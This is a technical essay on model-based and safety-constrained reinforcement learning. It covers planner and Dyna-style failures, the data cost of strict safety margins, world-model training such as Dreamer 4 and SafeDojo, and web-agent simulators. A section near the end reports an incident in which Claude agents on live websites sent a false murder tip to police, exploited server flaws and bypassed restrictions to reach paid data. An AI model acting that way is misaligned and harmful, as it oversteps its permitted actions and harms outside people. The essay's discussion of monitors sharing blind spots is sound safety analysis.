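The Gym scores are relative to an older model-free agent, and the others are raw scores divided by 1,000. TD-MPC2 scored less than a third as much as the model-free agents on Gym, an older set of simulated robots, but beat both on the humanoid without hands. MRS.Q, which is MR.Q with a planner and a few other changes, came first on three of the four suites. Chang and Fujimoto were testing their own agent, and Fujimoto also led the work on MR.Q, so a comparison by another group would be useful. Still, the table doesn't support the old view that model-based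 agents generally finish worse.

The accuracy of the dynamics model does not explain the differences in final performance. When Chang and colleagues simply added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q, MR.Q's Gym score fell from 1.46 to 0.67, although its model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's. The score fell because of how MR.Q estimates long-term return. It trains the estimate on actions its policy network would choose, but the planner collects data with different actions. The estimate is therefore too high for some actions with little data, and the planner picks those actions. To counter this, MRS.Q trains ten estimates and uses the lowest. With only two, its Gym score dropped by 0.63.

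An agent can also still need its planner after training. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that TD-MPC2 performs much worse when it uses only its policy network. A designer who needs fast decisions on a cheap processor might do better with a model-free agent. The one in *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) came within five percent of TD-MPC2 on 8 of 12 tasks, exceeded it on 4, and ran considerably faster.

### When imagined data stops learning

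The least favourable evidence concerns Dyna-style agents, which train a policy on a mixture of real and imagined steps. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) compared MBPO, the short-rollout method, with Soft Actor-Critic. MBPO is Soft Actor-Critic with imagined data added, so any difference between them comes from the model. On six Gym tasks, MBPO learned faster and finished higher. They then ran MBPO with the same settings on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine. On six of these, MBPO never improved on its random starting policy, while Soft Actor-Critic learned without difficulty. ALM, a newer Dyna-style agent built on a different model-free algorithm, failed in the same way.

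Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried bigger networks, other training schedules and periodic resets, but none of them closed the gap. When they replaced the learned model with the simulator, MBPO made progress on tasks where it had previously made none. On four of six tasks, however, it still did not consistently learn faster than Soft Actor-Critic, and they concluded that the problem was fundamental.

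A year later, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) found two more ordinary causes in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*. They traced the first to the way MBPO trains its model. One network predicts both the reward and the change in every state variable, and training reduces the combined error. If the reward is small compared with the other numbers, predicting it badly adds little to that error, so the network can fail to learn it. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, the predicted rewards stayed near zero even when the real ones were much higher. The model supplied 95% of the policy's training data, so the agent learned mostly from examples in which every action earned almost no reward.

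The second cause was that the network predicted the change in state instead of the next state. This is standard practice and works well for smooth motion, but on the humanoid it made the predictions much more uncertain.

The fix is to rescale each output separately and predict the next state directly. Neither change was enough alone, but together they let MBPO beat Soft Actor-Critic on five of the seven tasks where MBPO had failed (the second paper counts one more failure than the first), and it kept its good results on Gym. The two remaining tasks both involve a one-legged hopper. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil suspect the hopper's contact sensor, whose readings jump when the foot lands, and removing it solved one of the two tasks. The sensor cannot be the whole explanation, because in the earlier paper MBPO did worse than Soft Actor-Critic on the hopper even with a perfect model.

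More data would not have corrected the neglected reward, because an agent that predicts no reward anywhere keeps collecting the same poor data. Two descendants of MBPO that reject or penalise uncertain imagined steps also failed on the humanoid task until they received the same repair.

A model that predicts a safety cost could fail in the same way. Costs are zero in most steps and often small compared with a robot's speeds and joint angles. If training neglected the costs, the model's predictions of them would shrink towards zero and every plan would look safe. Neither paper tested this, but developers can check for it by measuring the error in predicted cost separately.

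### What a safety margin costs

A budget can lower the return even when the agent knows the environment perfectly. Suppose the robot has two routes to the door. The fast one earns 10 per trip and has an expected cost of 0.05, or one fall in 20 trips. The slow one earns 6 and never leads to a fall. With a budget of 0.02, the best policy chooses at random and takes the fast route 40% of the time, since 40% of 0.05 is 0.02. It earns 7.6 on average. An agent without a budget would earn 10, but the fair comparison for a cautious agent is 7.6, because no agent that keeps to this budget can average more.

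Now suppose the robot isn't sure of its cost estimates and keeps a margin $m$ below the budget. Its average return becomes

$$6+4\cdot\frac{0.02-m}{0.05}=7.6-80\,m$$

A margin of 0.01 halves the share of fast trips and lowers the average to 6.8. A margin of 0.02 rules out the fast route, and the robot earns 6.

The required margin depends on how much experience the robot has. If the true rate is 0.02 falls per trip, the robot needs the following numbers of trips before each margin is wide enough to cover random variation alone at 95% confidence.

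| Margin | Fast trips | Average return | Recorded trips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0% | 6.0 | 130 |
| 0.01 | 20% | 6.8 | 530 |
| 0.005 | 30% | 7.2 | 2,100 |
| 0.0025 | 35% | 7.4 | 8,500 |
| 0.00125 | 37.5% | 7.5 | 34,000 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many trips and recovers half of the remaining loss. Most of the lost return therefore comes back early, but recovering the last tenth of a point takes a very long time.

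The loss fades only if the robot gathers data about the fast route, which it never does with a margin of 0.02.

The number 80 in the formula is the Lagrange multiplier. It depends on the Slater constant, $\zeta$, which is the budget minus the cost of the safest policy, here 0.02. Moving from the best permitted policy to the safest one would reduce the robot's return by 1.6, and 1.6 divided by 0.02 is 80. When $\zeta$ is small, even a thin margin greatly reduces return, and a margin larger than $\zeta$ leaves no permitted policy.

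*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) proves a general version. Apart from errors in the predicted return and in the optimisation, a margin $\Delta$ reduces the return by at most $2\lambda\Delta$, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier. The factor is 2 because the model may overestimate the best policy's constraint cost by up to $\Delta$, and the policy must also clear the margin.

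### What strict safety costs in data

Vaswani and colleagues also worked out how much data an agent needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best permitted return. They distinguish a relaxed problem, in which the final policy may exceed the budget by up to $\varepsilon$, from a strict one, in which it may not exceed the budget at all. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples are

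$$n_{\text{relaxed}}\approx\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}\qquad\qquad n_{\text{strict}}\approx\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^2\,\zeta^2}$$

$S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and their product appears because the agent has to sample every combination. Because of the usual factor $1/\varepsilon^2$, halving the error takes four times the data. $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter, which is 100 if $\gamma = 0.99$. Doubling that number takes 8 times the data in the relaxed problem and 32 times in the strict one. Halving $\zeta$, the room below the budget, quadruples the data needed for the strict problem.

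The relaxed figure is the same as for an unconstrained problem, so a safety limit that allows small violations needs essentially no extra data. The strict figure is higher because a small error in the predicted cost can wrongly rule out the best policy, as it does in the route example. To lose no more than 0.1 of return there, the robot must know its cost to within about 0.001. Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case.

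Dividing one formula by the other shows the price of strictness:

$$\frac{n_{\text{strict}}}{n_{\text{relaxed}}}\approx\left(\frac{1/(1-\gamma)}{\zeta}\right)^2$$

The numerator is the largest possible discounted cost, if the cost of each step is at most 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100, and the usual Safety Gym budget is about 2.5 on the same scale. If the safest policy has no cost, $\zeta$ is 2.5 and strict safety takes about $40^2$, or 1,600, times as many samples. With the same amount of data, the strict agent's shortfall in return can be 40 times as large, though it still shrinks towards zero as data increases.

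When the budget is tight, even a small $\varepsilon$ in the relaxed problem can allow a large violation relative to the budget. An $\varepsilon$ of 1 is 1% of the largest possible cost, but it would let the policy exceed a budget of 2.5 by 40%. Limiting the excess to 10% of the budget takes 16 times as much data.

These results assume a simulator that can show the outcome of any action in any state, so they don't cover harm during learning. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) dropped that assumption and let the agent learn by running whole episodes. For episodes of $H$ steps, they found that $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough for the relaxed problem and $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ for the strict one, so learning from real episodes is about as efficient as learning from a simulator. The factor $1/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ also appears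 in the strict bound of *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), for agents that run indefinitely and do not discount the future.

Liu, Li and Yang guarantee zero violation only for the policy their algorithm finally returns. While it explores, the algorithm deliberately underestimates the cost of unfamiliar actions. Their measure of violations during training also sums the differences between cost and budget, so a cautious episode can cancel a dangerous one.

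*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) proves the stronger result that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs stays within the safety limits and the agent's shortfall after $T$ episodes is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Running four times as many episodes halves this bound, just as it would without a safety limit. This guarantee requires the agent to start with a policy known to be safe by some margin. If that policy's exact cost is unknown, the agent can use a conservative estimate and still avoid violations. If the agent has no such policy, it has to find one first, and the total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts.

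The two routes show how an agent can explore under such a guarantee. At first the robot knows nothing about the fast route, so it must assume that every trip on it ends in a fall. It can still take that route on one trip in 50, because the average chance of a fall per trip is then at most 0.02. Once its upper estimate of the fast route's risk drops to 0.1, it can take that route on one trip in five, which raises its average return to 6.8. As the estimate approaches the true value of 0.05, the share of trips on the fast route approaches 40% and the average return approaches 7.6. Mixing policies at random also gets around the gaps between safe policies that can trap ActSafe and SBSRL. But it works only because the limit applies to the average, so the first trips on the fast route might all end in falls.

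All these proofs assume finitely many states and actions. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) extends the analysis of the relaxed and strict problems to dynamics that depend linearly on a set of features. None of these results cover robots that learn from camera images with neural networks.

### When a model raises the final return

A model can also leave the agent with a better policy than real experience alone would. One reason is that the agent can practice more for each real step. Hafner and colleagues varied how many training updates DreamerV3 makes per real step, and more updates gave higher scores. They also tested networks from 12 million to 400 million parameters, and larger ones scored higher and needed fewer real steps. A developer can therefore improve performance by using more computing time instead of taking more risk, at least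 in the two environments they tested.

On long tasks, an agent with a learned model can succeed where others fail. In the DreamerV3 paper, every DreamerV3 agent trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps, without human recordings. None of the other agents in the comparison found any, though several got as far as an iron pickaxe.

Another reason is that a model can direct exploration towards places that might be rewarding. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) adds optimism to DreamerV3 and compares the two versions. On a task where a two-part arm must swing upright, the average score rose from 150 to 237, and from 8 to 35 when rewards were sparse. There was little to gain on tasks where DreamerV3 already did well. The score rose from 990 to 993 for balancing a pole and fell from 959 to 949 for catching a ball in a cup. None of these tasks has a safety limit.

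Planning can help too. On the humanoid with hands, MRS.Q scored 0.58 and MR.Q, which has no planner, 0.31.

### Recovering the lost return

If the model is limiting the policy's performance, the agent can rely more on real data towards the end of training. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found that, on two of the tasks where MBPO failed, returns fell as the share of imagined data rose. Zanger and colleagues' mixing rule requires half of the training data to be real if the ensemble's average disagreement on imagined data is twice the permitted level.

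Real steps do less harm late in training than early, because the policy is better by then. If the robot falls on 5% of its trips at the start and 1% near the end, 1,000 extra trips mean 50 falls early or 10 late. Before collecting more real data, a developer can train a copy of the policy on only the real data already recorded. If the copy does better than the original, errors in the learned model are probably lowering the original's performance.

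Longer rollouts are a less promising remedy. In Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's Gym experiments, MBPO did as well with one-step rollouts as with its original longer ones, and TD-MPC2 and MRS.Q plan only three steps ahead. Even with a perfect model, good action sequences are harder to find when they are longer. Chang and colleagues describe a chain of states in which one of ten actions leads forward and the other nine to a dead end. A planner that tries 1,000 random sequences has a 63% chance of finding a good one if it looks three steps ahead, but only a one in ten million chance if it looks ten steps ahead. A designer should therefore lengthen rollouts only while the measured errors in state, reward and cost all stay small and the real return keeps rising.

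Margins can shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of real episodes recorded. Those episodes have to come from policies similar to the current one, because a thousand safe trips on the slow route are little evidence about the fast one. A smaller margin also uses more of the budget. When the robot reduces its margin from 0.01 to 0.005, it earns 400 more units of reward per 1,000 trips and falls five more times, which the budget permits. A designer who thinks 80 units of reward per extra fall is too little should lower the budget, since the margin will keep shrinking as data accumulate.

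## Learned simulators for robots and software agents

Researchers have tested most safe model-based methods on small systems, such as a pole on a cart or a robot that drives around marked circles. The model usually learns from data on that one task. Larger systems can use models trained on broad data. A video generator can predict what a robot's camera will show after a movement, and a language model can predict what a website will do after a click. Such a model might have learned from other people's recordings that glasses break and payments are final, so the agent would not have to find out by trial and error. This helps only if the model's predictions are accurate in the situations where mistakes do damage.

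### A model between the agent and the world

Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, proposes that agents should do most of their training and testing in a world model. They would act in the real environment only to collect data and confirm results. The argument rests on five premises:

1. Reinforcement learning produces excellent agents when attempts are cheap, as in board games, mathematics and programming.
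2. In robotics, scientific research and computer use, attempts are slow, expensive or dangerous.
3. Imitation, offline reinforcement learning and hand-built simulators cannot make up for the missing attempts.
4. A model trained on broad data can predict results well enough to train and test an agent.
5. A little real experience can keep correcting both the model and the agent.

Being able to make many attempts clearly helps, but in games, mathematics and programming, a computer can also often check the result exactly. A learned simulator has to predict the score as well as the next state, which gives a policy more errors to exploit.

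Yang's claim about the cost of real attempts is well supported. Slow feedback also destabilises training, because the policy may have changed many times before the result of an action arrives. Standard algorithms weight each result by the ratio of the action's current probability to its probability when the agent chose it. If 100 updates each multiply that probability by 1.05, the weight reaches about 131, and a few such results can dominate training. Computer use is often fast, but an agent practising on a live account could transfer someone's money or take other irreversible actions.

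Yang also wants the model to predict how much time and computing power each action takes. A designer who wants to limit harm has to add a separate measure of harm.

### How well the alternatives do

Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent of Hafner and colleagues, learns from recorded gameplay, first to predict video and then to imitate the players and predict rewards. It then improves its policy by practising in rollouts generated by the video model. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for an agent that started from Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, and imitated the same recordings. Compared with imitation alone, practice in the model helped most with the hardest items and also made the agent faster.

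Dreamer 4's saving in real steps shrinks once human play is counted. At 20 frames per second, its 2,541 hours of human play contain about 183 million steps, while DreamerV3, which learned by playing, found diamonds within 100 million. Offline training moved the interaction from the agent to people, which makes learning safer only if people make fewer dangerous mistakes than a half-trained agent. The two results are a poor basis for comparing performance, because every DreamerV3 agent found a diamond at some point during training, while Dreamer 4's 0.7% is a share of test episodes. Neither result measures harm, such as how often the player died.

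On robot tasks, imitation can come closer to the performance of planning with a learned world model. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to improve an existing policy using 200 recorded attempts per task. On four simulated tabletop tasks, the original policy succeeded 65.2% of the time. Replacement policies trained with two offline reinforcement learning methods succeeded only 39.6% and 42.2% of the time, which supports Yang's low opinion of such methods. Retraining the original policy to imitate its own successful attempts raised the rate to 78.2%, compared with 80.9% for planning with a learned world model. However, the retraining needed access to the policy's weights and far more computing power.

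The strongest evidence against Yang's third premise comes from a simulator that people built. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on demonstrations by a real robot hand. Their method, SCORE, then improved the policy in a conventional physics simulation of the scanned scene, with no further real experience. The average success rate on eight real tasks rose from 37.8% to 89.9%, compared with 59.5% for the best competing method, and the robot needed 36.8% fewer steps.

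SCORE limits what the robot can learn from the simulator. The original policy turns a camera observation and a set of random numbers into an action. SCORE leaves that policy unchanged and trains a second, small policy to choose the numbers. The robot can then select the best of the actions the original policy could already produce, but cannot learn a new movement that works only in simulation. The main version also allows a small correction to each action for precision.

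Without this restriction, training in the same kind of simulator produced dangerous behaviour. In a ball-pushing task, the policy learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball, which succeeded in simulation but was unsafe on the real robot. Yu and colleagues describe such actions but don't count them, so their results measure success and speed but not how much the restriction reduced harm.

The restriction should also be useful with a learned simulator, because it keeps the policy near actions for which real data exist. Dreamer 4 uses a milder form, penalizing departures from the policy that imitates the players. Because of the restriction, SCORE can improve only what the original policy can already do. When Yu and colleagues replaced some perfect demonstrations of pinching a cube with ones that included deliberate misses and recoveries, the original policy did no better, but SCORE's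 success rate rose from 40% to 100%.

Hand-built simulation is therefore a serious alternative to a learned simulator on tabletop tasks, where engineers can scan the scene and the physics is well understood. Accurate simulations of a bank's website or a human customer are harder to build.

### Accuracy where actions are dangerous

The fourth premise matters most for safety, and Yang supports it mainly by noting that the training error of video models kept falling as they grew from 600 million to 8 billion parameters. But this error is an average, so it is a poor measure of how well the models predict rare accidents. Yang acknowledges that video models for robots hallucinate, that nobody understands well how they generalise, and that rare, high-stakes failures are still hard to model in simulated customer conversations.

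Dreamer 4 gives some reason for optimism about training on broad data. Hafner and colleagues trained the model on 2,541 hours of Minecraft videos but supplied the players' mouse and keyboard actions for only 100 of those hours. On two measures of image similarity, it gained 85% and 100% of the accuracy that the full set of actions would have added. In another test, the actions came only from the game's ordinary landscape. The model still achieved 76% and 80% of the full gain in two other regions, including one full of lava, that it had seen only in videos without actions. When they also left out the videos of those regions, the model predicted the lava region poorly.

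A robot's model might similarly learn about accidents from videos of people's mistakes, provided the videos include accidents. This would ease the coverage dilemma, which is that careful data contain few accidents to learn from. However, the similarity scores average over whole images, while a collision may depend on a few pixels.

People tested the model more directly by playing inside it. They completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or placing a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, so its predictions could omit a danger that had been out of view for longer.

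The choice of recordings affects how often a dynamics model predicts good outcomes. Half of Dreamer 4's training sequences show players accomplishing one of the chosen tasks. Hafner and colleagues trained the policy, but not the dynamics model, on these sequences to keep the model from predicting success too often. Recordings of careful people could similarly bias a model towards predicting safe outcomes.

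### SafeDojo

*SafeDojo* (2026) tests a broad video model together with a safety cost. It trains vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The arm has to move objects around a table without touching an obstacle. Training works as follows:

1. A policy that has learned from collision-free demonstrations proposes 16 attempts at the same task.
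2. The world model predicts a video of each attempt, eight movements at a time. It is a version of Wan 2.2, a general video generator, fine-tuned on robot recordings.
3. A success classifier scores every predicted image. A separate network, the safety head, estimates the probability of contact at each step from the model's internal state and the proposed movements.
4. The reward $r_i$ of attempt $i$ is its average success score. Its cost $c_i$ is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities.
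5. The policy becomes more likely to repeat attempts with a high score $A_i$.

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}-\eta\,\frac{c_i-\bar c}{\sigma_c}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\bar c$ are the averages over the 16 attempts, $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_c$ are the standard deviations, and $\eta$ is a Lagrange multiplier, which rises when the average cost exceeds a limit of 0.2. This limit can allow even a contact that the safety head predicts with certainty. If the contact lasts three steps and the head predicts no other risk, the cost is 3/16, or about 0.19.

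The world model and the safety head learned about collisions from recorded examples. For each of four groups of tasks, they trained on 1,500 recordings from a hand-built simulator, half of which contained a collision. In total, this took 3,000 recorded collisions before the policy began to practise. On held-out recordings, the safety head ranked a step with contact above one without it 91% to 97% of the time. This is good evidence of accuracy near danger, but only for dangers that someone had already simulated in large numbers.

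The first tests placed obstacles near the target object, as in training. The collision rates below are averages of the paper's results for individual tasks.

| Policy | Training | Tasks completed | Completed without collision | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Imitation only | 52.1% | 39.0% | 36.1% |
| AEGIS | Imitation, plus a geometric safety filter | 32.4% | 28.5% | 18.5% |
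| SafeVLA | Model-free, with a safety cost | 54.3% | 45.0% | 28.8% |
| WMPO | World model, no safety cost | 60.6% | 44.9% | 35.6% |
| SafeDojo | World model, with a safety cost | 64.5% | 53.3% | 27.3% |

SafeDojo completed 8.25 percentage points more tasks without a collision than SafeVLA. But it collided almost as often, so most of its advantage came from completing more tasks. The safety cost still mattered, since WMPO, which also trained in a world model, collided about as often as the original policy.

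The advantage disappeared when the obstacles stood further from the target but in the arm's path, a layout absent from training. SafeDojo completed 49.62% of these tasks without a collision and SafeVLA 49.50%, a difference of about one episode in 800. SafeDojo collided in 26.3% of episodes and SafeVLA in 24.1%. These figures describe the trained policies and don't measure collisions during training.

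The results on real robots were better. Over five tasks with ten trials each, SafeDojo completed 76% of trials, and 70% without touching the obstacle. SafeVLA completed 36% without contact. WoVR, a policy trained in a world model without a safety cost, completed 66%, but only 22% without contact. To adapt to the real robots, SafeDojo used 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no real collisions. Fifty trials are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is large. The policy appears to have learned something from simulated collisions that helped it avoid real obstacles, or at least a box placed on a table.

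The safety labels record only whether contact occurred, so a light touch counts as much as a violent blow.

### Planning while the robot works

The robot can also use a world model after training to correct a policy that is going wrong. Crosby and colleagues did this with π0.5, a leading vision-language-action policy. A monitor estimates whether the policy is making progress towards its goal. If progress stalls, a planner tries short sequences of actions in a small world model, executes the start of the best one and returns control to the policy. Each round of planning takes about a tenth of a second, so the robot can continue without pausing.

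Crosby and colleagues tested the planner on ten simulated tabletop tasks with starting positions they had made harder, and it raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%. They ran each of 3,000 trials with and without the planner from identical starting conditions to see what each intervention changed. The planner turned 369 failures into successes, but it also caused failures in 102 trials that had succeeded without it, nearly 5% of the original successes.

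The success rate for putting a wine bottle on a cabinet fell by one percentage point, partly because the world model sometimes hallucinated a firm grip on the thin bottle and the robot knocked it over. Crosby and colleagues count the fallen bottle as a failed task and do not measure harm separately. With a real glass bottle, an intervention that turned a slow success into a breakage would be worse than no intervention.

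When a real robot had to open a lunchbox, the planner raised the success rate from 40% (120 trials) to 60% (50 trials). The 120 earlier trials, 72 of which failed, also supplied training data, so this form of improvement still depended on failures on the real robot.

Dreamer 4, SafeDojo and this planner all learned their models once, from fixed recordings, so they do not test Yang's fifth premise, that real experience will keep correcting the model. The coverage dilemma limits that premise, because real experience can correct a false prediction about a dangerous action only if someone has taken that action.

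### Predicting clicks and tool calls

Software agents must also choose between trying an action and predicting its result. *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) gives the example of an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable item because it cannot predict what a click will do. The paper found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading language models at the time, struggled to predict the outcomes of their actions but made better decisions when given those predictions. Current models are much stronger, so the first finding may no longer hold.

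WebDreamer, introduced in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), uses a language model as the simulator. For each candidate action, the model writes a short description of how the page would change, then proposes a next action and predicts its result. A language model scores the simulated sequences, and the agent executes the first action of the highest-scoring one. With three candidates and two steps each, the agent simulates six steps for every real action. If it tried all three candidates on the live site instead, it would have to undo two of them, which may be impossible after a purchase.

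Such predictions could screen out irreversible actions, but they have to be very accurate because dangerous clicks are rare. Suppose that one click in 1,000 would do irreversible harm, and that the model catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 2% of harmless clicks. Out of 100,000 clicks, it flags 90 dangerous ones and about 2,000 harmless ones, and misses 10 dangerous ones. Fewer than one in twenty of the flagged clicks is dangerous, so a person reviewing them may soon stop reading the warnings.

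Language models can also generate training experience. DreamGym, from *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), uses this approach to reduce the cost of real interaction. Its model reasons step by step about the agent's action, the task and the history so far, then writes the next state. It draws on a store of past interactions and creates new tasks that are difficult but solvable for the current agent. The paper reports consistent gains within the generated environments and after transfer to real ones.

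DreamGym is designed more to produce instructive experience than to copy the environment exactly. An agent can learn to search an online shop from simulated pages that no real shop would display, but it can learn which button charges a credit card only if the model correctly predicts what that button does.

Yang proposes having a model generate a working imitation of an application, which the agent can click through without moving real money. The main difficulty is that parts of the real system are hidden. The imitation may look identical to the real site, but only the company that runs the site has the code that processes payments. The model has to guess the rules in that code, and those rules are often what makes a click irreversible.

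### What happened on live websites

An agent that practises on the open internet can cause harm outside the exercise. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was told in one automated test to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. The model submitted a tip saying it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description.

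Other Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers and bypassed restrictions to reach paid data. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, reports that models also filed visa forms, and Moon (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, describes interference with government sites. Anthropic called the impact minimal. The police system marked the fake murder tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to detect and report it.

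These incidents support Yang's claim that real interaction can be harmful even when each step is quick. The false tip would not have reached anyone if it had been submitted to a simulated copy of the police site.

However, a model that screened each click might not have stopped it. Submitting a form usually leads to a thank-you page, so an accurate prediction of the next page would look like success. The harm comes later, when an officer spends time on a false lead. To detect that harm, the model has to predict effects on people outside the browser, and the safety penalty has to include those effects. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. A simulator that penalized only violations of these rules might have treated the tip as harmless.

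Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. This prevents further incidents during those evaluations, but makes the results depend more on how closely the test environment resembles the real internet.

### When the same model trains and tests the agent

Yang suggests using the world model as an easy test before an agent acts in the real environment. If the agent also trained in that model, the test will miss the same problems that training missed. Wang and colleagues call this a common-mode failure, in which parts of a system fail together because they share data or internal representations.

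Suppose a world model recognises 900 out of 1,000 dangerous situations. A policy trained inside it learns to avoid those 900 but not the other 100. A test in the same model misses those 100 too, so the policy appears safe. A second model that also misses 10% of dangers, but independently of the first, would find about 90 of the 100.

In practice, two models often miss the same things. If each misses a share $p$ of all dangers and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the second model misses this share of the dangers that the first one missed:

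$$p+\rho\,(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.1$ and a correlation of 0.5, this is 55%, so the second model would find only 45 of the 100 remaining dangers, although it recognises 90% of dangers in general. An evaluator's overall accuracy can therefore be a poor measure of the protection it adds.

Several of these systems combine roles that a cautious designer might separate. WebDreamer uses language models both to predict what an action does and to score the result. Dreamer 4 uses one network to predict images, actions, rewards and long-term returns, but Hafner and colleagues took precautions. They withheld the agent's task from the part that predicts images, so it cannot learn that a player looking for diamonds tends to find them. They also kept the shared network fixed while training the policy. Most importantly, they measured success in the actual game, and the SafeDojo team measured it on real robots.

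The planner of Crosby and colleagues uses the same estimate of progress to decide when to intervene and to choose the best imagined future. If the estimate mistakes a dead end for progress, the planner may steer towards it while the monitor fails to intervene. A different estimate that they tried still detected failures well but was worse for planning. On four tasks, the success rate fell from 80.9% to 67.8%, and the number of ruined successes rose from 38 to 120. An estimate's good results as a monitor therefore do not show that it is safe to optimise.

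A different kind of simulator can make the evaluator more independent. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes WorldCoder, in which a language model writes a Python program that simulates the environment. Developers can read the program, run it on recorded events and correct any wrong rules. But the program will still omit any danger that the language model did not learn about. A language model from another company may also add less independence than it seems to, because the two models probably learned from much of the same text. Records of real accidents are a better check if developers keep them out of the training data of both the world model and the agent.
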